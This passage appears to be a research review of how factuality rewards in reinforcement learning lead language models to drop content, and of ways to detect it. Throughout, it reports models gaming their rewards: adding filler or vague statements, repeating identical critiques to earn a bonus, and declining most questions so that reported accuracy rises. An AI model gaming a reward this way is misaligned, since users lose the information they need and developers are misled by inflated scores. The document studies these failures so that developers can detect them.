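In an earlier paper, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with a reward for answers in which the evidence supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little detail and used no KL penalty. The number of claims per answer fell by one third to two thirds, depending on the model and the test. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims made little difference to accuracy. The researchers also tried two stronger incentives for detail. A bonus for beating the original model's answers on information content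 did not restore the number of claims. A bonus tied to the number of claims did, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the incentives they compared.

### An all-or-nothing reward that kept the correct claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they searched the web for each prompt and stored up to ten relevant pages. During training, a retriever picked the eight passages that best matched the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer against them at once, without splitting it into claims. The reward was 1 if the passages did not contradict the answer and 0 if they did. The checking model's instructions state that "omitting information is not a factual error", so the reward did not directly encourage complete answers.

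On Qwen3-8B, the average share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent over two tests, which Chen, Asai and colleagues report as a 39.3 per cent reduction. For one of the tests, which asks for biographies, they also counted claims:

| Claims per biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Correct | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Not supported | 21.2 | 5.0 |

After training, the answers contained fewer than half as many claims but nearly as many correct ones. The level of detail hardly changed, so the drop does not appear to be specificity gaming, although the total alone would suggest it.

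Chen, Asai and colleagues also measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model and corrects for length. With the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, a relative drop of 1.4 per cent, even though its answers became shorter. With a continuous reward, the share of claims supported according to VeriScore, the score fell to 42.2, a relative drop of 22.8 per cent. The gap was narrower on the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with the continuous one.

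The model trained on the continuous reward exploited it by adding true but irrelevant facts (filler) and by replacing details with general statements that are hard to get wrong (vagueness). That reward appears to have been only the share of claims that were supported, without the terms for detail and relevance that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds, so the comparison provides little evidence about the fuller reward.

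Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their result to combining a checker that judges the whole answer with a reward of either one or zero. They tried three variants: making the reward pass/fail with a VeriScore threshold of 0.5, counting only contradicted claims as errors, and having the checker rate answers from 0 to 10. All three made the model's answers less useful. However, *From Refuse to Richness* also used a one-or-zero reward for the whole answer, and this did not prevent omission.

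Nobody checked which correct claims survived. A biography with 8.6 correct claims might have lost the person's main achievement and gained a birthplace without changing the count. The AlpacaEval score is some reassurance, because a judge would probably mark down answers with obvious gaps, but AlpacaEval covers different prompts.

### Why the results might differ

The two studies share a training algorithm, GRPO, and one of their models, Qwen3-4B. They differ in most other respects.

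| | Wang and colleagues (2026) | Chen, Asai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An answer fails if | any factual sentence lacks support | retrieved passages contradict it |
| Training prompts | half with a document, half open | open requests with checkable facts |
| KL coefficient | no figure given | 0.001 (8B), 0.003 (4B) |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Penalty for short answers | fixed | none |
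| Early stopping | none described | after a 10% drop on any utility test |
| Measure of completeness | rubric coverage | correct claims, AlpacaEval |

How a checker treats unsupported statements could greatly affect how much a model gains from shorter answers. Suppose an answer makes 14 statements, and a strict checker finds support for each with a probability of 0.76, partly because some true statements don't appear in the documents. If the statements are independent, the full answer passes about 2 per cent of the time and one half as long about 15 per cent, so halving the answer multiplies the expected reward by about seven. Now suppose a lenient checker rejects only contradicted statements, and finds a contradiction in 3 per cent of them. The pass rates become 65 and 81 per cent, so halving the answer raises the expected reward by only about a quarter. Leniency can't be the whole explanation,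 though, because the variant that counted only contradicted claims as errors still lowered the AlpacaEval score.

There is more direct evidence for the KL penalty's role. With a weak penalty, Chen, Asai and colleagues got very short answers, similar to those in the early runs of Wang and colleagues. But the same weak setting worked for Qwen3-8B, so a weak penalty alone is not enough to cause the problem.

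Early stopping apparently did little to preserve the binary reward's AlpacaEval score. AlpacaEval was one of the tests that could stop a run, but runs typically lasted the full 2,000 steps, except those with the continuous reward, which the researchers stopped at 1,000.

The prompts and the tests may explain more than any of these. An untrained model that writes a biography from memory gets most of its claims wrong, so it can drop many of them and lose little. With a document to read, most of its claims are right, and a much shorter answer has to omit some of them. The 2025 results from Wang and colleagues (2025) show both patterns with a single reward. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives these counts of correct claims per answer, for the runs in which the reward looked only at the final answer:

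| Model and test | Total claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, supplied document | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, supplied document | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |

MiMo's biographies resemble those of Chen, Asai and colleagues in that they lost about half of their claims but kept most of the correct ones. When MiMo answered from a document, it lost half of its correct claims. Qwen followed the biography pattern less closely. It lost over two fifths of its correct claims about people, although the number of correct claims rose to 6.1 in a second version of the training, which also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. Both models made fewer correct claims about supplied documents in both versions.

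The two main results may contradict each other less than they seem to. Chen, Asai and colleagues counted correct claims where false ones were plentiful, while Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence of omission comes from documents, where false claims were scarce. This difference doesn't settle the matter, because neither study isolates the cause. Isolating it would take runs that change one feature at a time, for example the strict reward with and without a KL penalty. An easier first step would be to use the rubrics from *From Refuse to Richness* to score the Qwen3-4B model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained.

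### A later rerun

In 2026, Luo and colleagues trained five models with the binary reward. Precision barely changed, by between −1.8 and +2.4 points. Recall fell by at most 3.2 points on the Qwen models and rose by 12 to 13 points on two Llama models. The Llama models had also received extra fine-tuning to reason before answering, which may explain some of that rise.

The rerun reproduced little of the original gain. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's precision from about 24 to 54 per cent, but in the rerun it fell from 30.7 to 29.6. Differences in checkers and training settings could be responsible. Other methods have also been hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five it examined. Since the reward hardly improved precision in the rerun, the small losses of recall don't show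 that a model can become much more accurate without leaving things out.

Luo and colleagues proposed training models on answers from which another model had removed or softened the doubtful parts. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2 to 70.8 but lowered its recall from 79.4 to 73.1. The true loss of detail may be larger, because this recall measure is capped, so an answer with more correct claims than is typical can lose some of them without scoring lower.

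## Classifiers, probes and preference models as the source of reward

The experiments above used fact-checkers as the source of reward. Developers also train models against classifiers, probes and models of human preference. Which omissions can lower the policy's reward depends largely on what the scorer takes as input.

| Source of reward | Input | What the input lacks | Likely effect on outputs |
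|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Source document and summary | Which points the reader needs | Shorter or vaguer |
| Toxicity or style classifier | Often only the new text | The original text | Deletion |
| Probe | Internal activity of a model reading a claim | Claims the answer doesn't make | Depends on what happens to flagged claims |
| Preference model | Prompt and whole answer | A list of needed content | Longer and broader |
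| Score for written critiques | A model's critiques and a person's | Valid points the person didn't make | Depends on the formula |

### Entailment classifiers and summaries

A document entails a summary if anyone who accepts the document should also accept the summary. An entailment classifier takes both texts and estimates the probability that the document entails the summary. A summary follows from a document only if every claim in it does, so adding a claim can lower an accurate classifier's estimate but never raise it. As a reward, the classifier is therefore a softer version of the all-or-nothing score. The rent-only summary scores very well on it, and so does any sentence copied from the contract, even one that covers only a minor point such as where to leave the bins.

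In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a news summariser with reinforcement learning. The reward was the average probability that a human-written summary entailed each sentence of the model's summary. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied the reward by the length of the model's summary divided by the length of the human one. A summary half as long as the human one then gets half the reward it otherwise would. The published formula doesn't cap this ratio, so it also rewards summaries for being longer than the human one. They trained the model to imitate human summaries at the same time, which probably limited the length of its summaries.

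In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) dropped the length factor and relied on a KL penalty instead. They worked mainly with XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Earlier research found that only about a fifth of these summaries follow from their articles, so models that imitate them learn to make things up. They started from such a model, Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters. The reward, given at the end of each summary, was the logarithm of the classifier's probability of entailment.

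They trained one model with a light KL penalty and another with a penalty twice as heavy. The second model also sampled less varied summaries during training. Human raters then answered yes-or-no questions about 100 summaries from each model.

| | Before | Light penalty | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Raters find it fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
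| Raters find it salient | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Raters find it concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The summaries became 18 per cent shorter with the light penalty and 7 per cent shorter with the heavier one. Roit and colleagues explain that the policy learned to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies. They examined 60 cases from the heavier-penalty run in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed between two points in training, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the summary had lost a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. For example, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In another 13, a broader phrase had replaced a specific one, such as "returned to Earth" for astronauts who had "landed in Florida". The classifier therefore rewarded summaries for omitting details as well as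 for making them vaguer.

This is hard to call specificity gaming, because the raters who judged salience found the shorter summaries more relevant. Perhaps that was because much of what the policy dropped was invented, as with the biographies in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. But the raters had no list of what each summary should contain, and a reader might well want to know that the arrest was for manslaughter.

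Copying was less of a problem than the theory suggests. After training, a slightly larger share of the summaries' words came from the article, but the copied passages stayed short and were shorter than those from two competing methods.

The clearest failure came from the smallest model, T5-Base (220 million parameters). Its summaries shrank to half the length of the human ones while its entailment score rose. Roit and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. A larger policy may be able to meet several objectives at once, and a KL penalty based on a larger starting model may penalize uninformative text more strongly. Larger models don't always avoid the problem, though, since the much larger models in *From Refuse to Richness* also lost needed content.

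With the light penalty, the classifier accepted 95 per cent of summaries, but raters found only 57 per cent fully supported. In most of the failures, the summary had added a name, number, place or role that wasn't in the article. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although his job didn't appear in the article. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so training did little to discourage them and instead discouraged whichever details the classifier scored low.

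More recent work has moved away from a single entailment score. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines several weak factuality measures to decide which of two summaries is better, and discards pairs on which the measures disagree strongly. It uses pairs with similar wording, which should prevent a much shorter summary from winning, but a summary that is identical except for one missing phrase could still win.

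Other methods reward a summary for what a reader could recover from it. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to condense an AI agent's history. A judge compares blocks of the history, reconstructed with the summary's help, against the originals and scores both precision and recall, so omissions lower the reward. Since this alone would favour very long summaries, the reward also includes a length penalty. In *MaxIM* (2026), rewarding summaries only for being informative led to a contradiction rate of 6.48 per cent on chatbot conversations, compared with 4.27 per cent for the full method, which adds a consistency term.

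### Rewriting to satisfy a classifier

An entailment classifier can compare the new text with a source document, but classifiers that reward a style of writing often receive only the new text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a model to continue prompts without toxic language. The reward was 1 minus the toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used detector. Perspective ran on the model's output alone, so any bland sentence would earn a high reward.

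The paper also describes training with a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused. The model learned faster with these rewards. But they add up to the toxicity of an empty text minus that of the finished text, so the total still doesn't measure what the text is about.

Losing detail may not matter much in open-ended continuation, where there is no original to preserve, but it matters in rewriting. Suppose a tenant posts "That crook kept my 1,800-euro deposit" and a model has to make it civil. "I had a problem with my landlord" would pass a toxicity classifier but leave out the complaint. Similarly, a plain-language classifier would pass a simplified contract that omitted the clause on leaving early, and might well score it higher than a complete version, since such clauses are hard to read.

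A biased classifier can make a model stop covering whole topics. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) reports that existing methods of reducing toxicity damaged models' ability to cover subjects related to marginalised groups. It proposes a reward model built to reduce the bias that links identities with toxicity.

*Text Detoxification* (2025) compares two earlier systems that rewrite toxic posts. DetoxLLM removed toxicity well but kept little of the original meaning, while YOPO kept most of the meaning but left more toxicity. The paper's own method optimises both detoxification and semantic similarity to the original. Because the comparison covers finished systems, it doesn't isolate how much meaning is lost by using a classifier as the reward, and measurements that do are hard to find. Rewarding similarity may also do little to prevent small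 omissions, because a rewrite that drops only "1,800-euro" still closely resembles the post.

With some classifiers, a text needs a certain amount of content to score well, but only of one kind. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes a text profile of a user from several sources, and one version of the reward is the probability a predictor assigns to the correct label given the profile. The policy learned to write mostly about the user's activities and included little from the other sources. According to the paper, the policy prioritised the features that most increased the predictor's confidence and ignored information that had only a marginal effect. This is closer to the rent-only summary than the toxicity case is, because the profile keeps its strongest points and drops the rest. The evidence comes from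 reading example outputs rather than from a count.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input instead of its words. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. They estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

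The probes' training data came from about 77,000 long answers that Gemma wrote to factual questions. Gemini extracted some five million checkable claims from these answers, looked each one up and labelled it. The probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activations before reinforcement learning began.

1. The policy writes a long answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads it. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The pipeline flags claims that reach 0.7.
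3. In a separate context, the policy writes 32 responses to a flagged claim. Each response maintains the claim, retracts it or corrects it.
4. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions.
5. Training reinforces the higher-scoring responses.

Because the probes run on a frozen copy, the policy can't earn a better score by changing its own internal activity.

A probe trained to judge whether a response fixes an error isn't trained to measure whether the response is readable or specific. Prasad and colleagues therefore define the reward as a product of three terms, legibility, substance and the probe's score, so that high scores on two terms can't make up for failing the third. In practice, an illegible or badly formatted response gets −0.2 and one without substance gets 0. Any other correction gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

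The substance test guards against vagueness by requiring a retraction to name what it withdraws and a correction to give a specific replacement. A stricter test checks whether the correction supplies the right amount of information compared with the original claim, and caps the reward at 0.65 if it doesn't. If the false claim were "in 1987", "in the 1980s" would presumably fail. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, and a policy could otherwise earn steady rewards by withdrawing everything, so the pipeline multiplies retraction scores by 0.65 and lowers them further when retractions exceed 40 per cent of responses.

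The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in false claims. Ten points come from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 come from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 come from the errors that these insertions resolve.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the policy had simply learned to make fewer claims. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. That check covers only the policy without insertions, which accounts for 10 of the 58 points. In the setting that produced all 58 points, the count fell to 59.1. The paper's detailed results allow a fuller comparison, averaged here over three runs.

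| | Checkable claims | Unsupported | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.6 | 17.5 | 46 |
| Trained, nothing inserted | 63.4 | 15.8 | 48 |
| Trained, with insertions | 59.1 | 9.6 | 50 |

The total fell by less than the number of unsupported claims, so there is no sign that the answers lost detail overall. However, the last column includes claims that Gemini could not settle, and with insertions it may also count claims in the inserted text. It also does not show whether the answers kept the content that readers needed. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9 per cent of 999 comparisons that included completeness as a criterion, but these comparisons again covered only the case without insertions.

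The training setup probably explains most of this. The reward applies to the policy's responses about flagged claims, not to the long answer, so leaving a claim out of the answer doesn't increase the reward. If developers instead rewarded answers for having few flagged claims, the same probes would supply a reward for truth alone, and as with other such rewards, the policy could increase it by saying less.

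The reward gives the policy no incentive to defend true claims that the probe flags by mistake, because maintaining a claim earns at most 0 and a substantive correction earns at least 0.1. There is about one such claim per answer. When challenged, the original model stood by nearly two fifths of them, while the trained model stood by almost none. In about 3 per cent of answers with insertions, a wrong intervention early on disrupted the rest of the answer. Asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model said partway through that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

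### Preference models and the pull towards length

Preference-trained reward models often reward length, although they score the whole answer and so can in principle penalize omissions. Roit and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts illustrate the contrast with an entailment reward. Their starting model wrote summaries averaging 27.7 tokens, and training with the entailment reward shortened them to 26.6. Summaries from an earlier system trained on human preferences for the same task averaged 37.1 tokens.

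*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias and four others. For each bias, a language model took answers to 100 questions and rewrote each one to exaggerate a single feature, such as wordiness or vagueness. It then rewrote the result to undo the change, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Human raters chose between the two versions, as did four open reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded).

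The models preferred the wordier version about 60 per cent of the time. They disagreed with people more on vagueness, contradicting the human majority on more than half of those pairs, which is worse than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise says that it "helps with weight" and "supports health", while a specific one says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation.

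Both biases work against the rent-only summary, which is short and specific. They favour a vague summary that covers more of the contract's topics and sounds more complete, but it may serve the tenant no better because it gives none of the figures. A policy trained with a preference model can therefore also lose needed content, by mentioning every topic without giving any details.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up such habits from imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the answer with list formatting in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer used it. The five features' correlation with human choices on the rewritten pairs averaged −0.12, while their correlation with the reward models' choices averaged +0.36.

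They then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated bias. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about four points for flattery and nearly five for list formatting, two features the models had not been overvaluing. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

A simpler repair is to subtract a length penalty from the reward model's score. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. This would take 0.40 points off a full, 400-character summary of the rental contract and 0.04 off a 40-character summary that covers only the rent. The full summary would therefore stay ahead only if it led by more than 0.36 points before the deduction. Under the Bradley–Terry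 model, a lead of 0.36 corresponds to a 59 per cent chance that a person prefers the full summary, so the penalty would reverse any weaker preference for it.

In tests with the reward model FsfairX, the penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1 to 93.5 per cent on pairs where the better answer was longer, but raised it from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent where the better answer was shorter. That is a net gain if both kinds of pair are equally common. A stronger method estimates how scores vary with length and removes the trend. On a benchmark that separates substance from style, it lowered accuracy from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent where the better answer also had the more elaborate style, and raised it from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent where the better answer had the plainer style. Overall accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent, so the correction had mostly reversed the bias.

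The effect carried over to models trained on the corrected scores. Shinoda and colleagues used a small reward model, GRM, to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The trained model's answers averaged 2,193 characters without a correction and 1,571 with the length penalty, well below the original model's 1,968. The penalty lowered the win rate from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5 to 44.5. The two win rates can't both be fair measures of quality, and nobody counted what the shorter answers left out. The penalty removed mostly padding if the adjusted rate is right, but it also removed some useful text if the raw rate is right.

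Shinoda and colleagues' own method avoids this trade-off by acting inside the reward model. It finds the neurons whose activity tracks features such as length and bold text, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, and holds them at typical values. Accuracy did not fall on pairs where the correct answer was longer, but on the other pairs it barely rose, from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent for FsfairX.

### Deleting content to test the judge

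The most direct way to test whether a scorer detects missing content is to remove some from a good answer and score both versions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) did this with AI-written clinical notes, comparing eight LLM judge designs on pairs of a clean note and a flawed copy. On the scale used here, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two.

The eight designs scored between 0.792 and 0.944 on added or altered content, but between 0.500 and 0.634 on omissions. A judge that answered only whether the note was faithful did no better than chance on omissions, as expected, since a note with a missing allergy can be entirely faithful. Asking about completeness as well helped surprisingly little. The best design asked about both, gave a graded score and combined eight samples, and reached only 0.634.

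Within that design, the result depended on how much was gone and how important it was.

| What the deletion left | Score | Importance of the fact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.690 | Critical | 0.683 |
| A fragment | 0.607 | Supporting | 0.586 |
| A restatement elsewhere | 0.526 | Peripheral | 0.568 |

A policy trained against such a judge would lose little reward for an omission, and would gain none. But if developers add a term for factual precision, that term decides between two answers that the judge scores about equally, and it favours the shorter one. Adding an LLM judge to a truth-only reward may therefore protect completeness less than it seems to.

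Judges overlook omissions partly because they often don't have the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that general-purpose judges usually get the user's prompt and the answer, and only sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. A judge that hasn't seen a rental contract can't know that it contains a fee for leaving early, so it can't notice when an answer omits the fee. Access to the source is not enough, however. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a cut version and asked what was missing. Models of that time did poorly, although a simple comparison program could have solved the task.

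Researchers have built similar tests for other material. *C2-Faith* (2026) removes between 10 and 70 per cent of the middle steps from correct chains of mathematical reasoning to test whether judges can assess completeness. *BabelJudge* (2026) cuts the end off answers and strips out names. It also pads answers with repeated sentences to test for the opposite bias. Using both deletion and padding is sensible because a judge that simply prefers longer text would pass the deletion test but fail the padding test.

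All of these tests cover language models acting as judges. Comparable deletion figures don't seem to exist for reward models that output a single number. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method could easily produce them if the rewriting model removed one needed point from an answer, keeping the length about the same, instead of making the answer vaguer.

### Reward models that write critiques

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually train them on whether the choice matches a person's, but with two options a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed in 26 per cent of cases. The figure was 44 per cent for one specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model.

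They therefore rewarded the critiques too. Another language model extracts the main points from the model's critique and from a person's critique of the same pair, then measures how well the two sets match. As with factual claims, precision is the share of the model's points that the person's critique supports, and recall is the share of the person's points that the model's critique covers.

Recall failed as a training reward, even though a version of it had agreed with the researchers' hand labels 94 per cent of the time on 49 cases, more than any other measure they tried. The model learned to write too many critiques to raise its recall, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward went up.

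They then switched to an F-score and gave a bonus only when it exceeded 0.5 and the model had also chosen the right answer. At first, this produced better reward models than training on the choice alone. In longer runs, the policy learned to exploit this reward too, by repeating identical critiques. The critiques became very long and the bonus kept rising, while the choices became less accurate.

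Repeating a point adds nothing to recall if the scorer counts distinct points, but it can still raise precision, and with it the F-score. Suppose the person made two points, and the model matches one of them and adds two that don't match. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F-score is 0.40, which is too low to earn the bonus. If the model writes the matching point four times, a scorer that counts every copy finds four matches in six. Precision rises to 2/3 and the F-score to 0.57, which earns the bonus. Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

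They used precision alone only as a measure for comparison, not as a training reward. Training on it would probably reward the critic for making a single safe point, as with factual claims, although this is an inference from the formula, not a result. The safest criticism often points out a visible error, so a critic that stopped there could overlook content missing from an answer, and any policy it helped train could learn to leave such content out.

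Even the F-score version may have shifted attention in that direction. The critic trained on human feedback used "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often than a critic trained only on its choices, and "comprehensive", "detailed" and "lacks" less often. Word counts are weak evidence, and Wang, Wang and colleagues read the change as a move from superficial praise to real diagnosis. When they used the two critics to train another model, the critic trained on human feedback led to shorter answers, which judges preferred in 52 per cent of comparisons and rejected in 39 per cent. Those answers were apparently better overall, but the comparison didn't measure coverage.

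## How to detect that content has been dropped

A model's factual precision can rise because it makes fewer mistakes or because it leaves out most of what it used to say. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a study from October 2026, the model with the highest precision on biographies wrote answers averaging three words.

### Five methods on one benchmark

The researchers rebuilt five published methods for making language models more factual and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers already sorted into better and worse by an automatic score. KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO use reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues, introduced the method that the researchers call FactGRPO.

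All the models then answered 495 requests for biographies and 253 factual requests from Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore checked their claims against web search results. These prompts have no list of needed facts, so recall here compares the number of supported claims with K, which is 20 for biographies.

| Biographies | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 |
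| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.436 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 |

FAITH has the highest precision, although its average answer contains less than half a supported claim. Its lead over the untrained model is not statistically significant in this table, but it becomes significant once the researchers discount irrelevant claims. The untrained model's precision then falls to 0.283, while FAITH's stays at 0.372 because a three-word answer is too short for filler. A filter meant to remove filler can therefore make a narrow model look better.

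FAITH shows signs of specificity gaming, but the reward probably didn't cause them. The first training stage, supervised fine-tuning on quiz questions with short answers, cut the average biography from 274 words to three, and the reinforcement learning that followed left it at three. Developers who compared only the original and finished models might well have blamed the reward, so it helps to take measurements after every stage.

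None of the other four methods raised precision significantly on either set of prompts. In the first FactGRPO run, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On Alpaca-Fact, precision rose by 2.8 points and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. These changes suggest narrowing, but they are small and come from a single run.

### Scores that rise when a model declines

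Refusals can distort a score even more than short answers do. KnowRL's developers report accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and leave out the questions that the model declines. The researchers tested the developers' own trained model on 500 of these questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
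| Reported accuracy | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The published accuracy rose from 1.92 to 4.56 per cent because the trained model attempted about 35 questions instead of about 450. The calculation is right, but the trained model answers fewer questions correctly.

Refusals can also spread quickly during training. When the researchers retrained KnowRL with the learning rate in its released code, refusals rose from 1 per cent of answers in the first fifth of the run to 85 per cent in the third fifth. Refusals stayed near 0.2 per cent when the researchers used the lower learning rate and initial fine-tuning stage described in the KnowRL paper.

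FLAME shows a milder version of the effect. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, it got 21.5 per cent of the questions it attempted right, compared with 18.1 per cent for the untrained model. But it declined 851 questions, up from 812, and got 32 right, down from 34.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) warns that accuracy on attempted questions "incentivizes hedging". On its test of factual recall, GPT-5 mini got 49.6 per cent of attempted questions right and GPT-5.1 got 48.7. Of all questions, GPT-5 mini got only 16.0 per cent right, because it declined two thirds of them, while GPT-5.1 got 43.2. Some users may still prefer GPT-5 mini, since it answered at most 16 per cent of all questions wrongly, compared with up to 46 per cent for GPT-5.1. Both measures matter, but accuracy on attempted questions alone does not show how many questions a model declined.

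### Choices that move the score

An evaluator's choices can hide a loss of content or exaggerate a gain, even when the answers are identical. On Alpaca-Fact, the FAITH method's precision was either 0.101 or 0.781, depending on how the evaluator treated answers without claims. The ratio of these figures implies that only about one answer in eight contained a checkable claim. A reader who didn't know this would see 0.781 as a large improvement on the untrained model's 0.618.

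The choice of K matters too, because it usually depends on which models are in the pool. The researchers rescored the same biographies with five pools:

| Pool used to set K | K | F-score, untrained model | F-score, FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.164 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.049 |
| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
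| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.034 |

Adding terse models to the pool lowers K and makes every model's recall appear higher. FAITH's F-score is almost five times as high with the first pool as with the last. If developers recalculate K after training, a policy that has learned to say less can lower the standard for its own recall. They should fix K before training or measure recall against a list of needed points.

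Relevance is harder to judge because VeriScore gives filler full credit. When the prompt requested a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the first FactGRPO model output a statement that it might have no information about him, followed by a description of the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer received 0.84 from the factual part of the reward and nothing for relevance. VeriScore also counts repeated claims separately, so repetition can make an answer appear more detailed.

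For the models that answered at length, discounting irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. But it also lowered the untrained model's precision by 7 and 13 points, so most of the irrelevant claims were there before training. Developers need to count irrelevant claims before training as well as after to tell whether a reward has made them more common.

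The labels are uncertain. Two members of the research team checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other 78 per cent of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim, and VeriScore matched 84 per cent of their shared verdicts. Most of VeriScore's errors were rejections of supported claims, so the precision figures are probably too low. The model that labelled relevance was correct on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so the drop of 4 to 15 points is an upper limit on the effect of filler.

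The study provides limited evidence about how well the five methods work at full scale. The researchers trained small adapters, which add a limited set of new weights to a frozen model, and did one training run per method. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The findings about measurement are more reliable because most of them come from rescoring the same answers.

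### What to record before and after training

It helps to compare the model's answers to the same prompts before training and after each stage, using the same generation settings. Each measure of dropped content has a weakness that another can cover.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Supported claims as a share of all claims, with empty answers reported separately | Omission and filler |
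| Supported claims | Count each distinct claim once | Whether anyone needed the claims |
| Coverage | Share of a fixed list of needed points that the answer contains | False claims elsewhere in the answer |
| Filler claims | Supported claims that don't help to answer the question | Omission |
| Refusals | Share of prompts that the model declines | Answers that quietly leave things out |
| Win rate | Preferences of a judge that played no part in training | Which content is missing |

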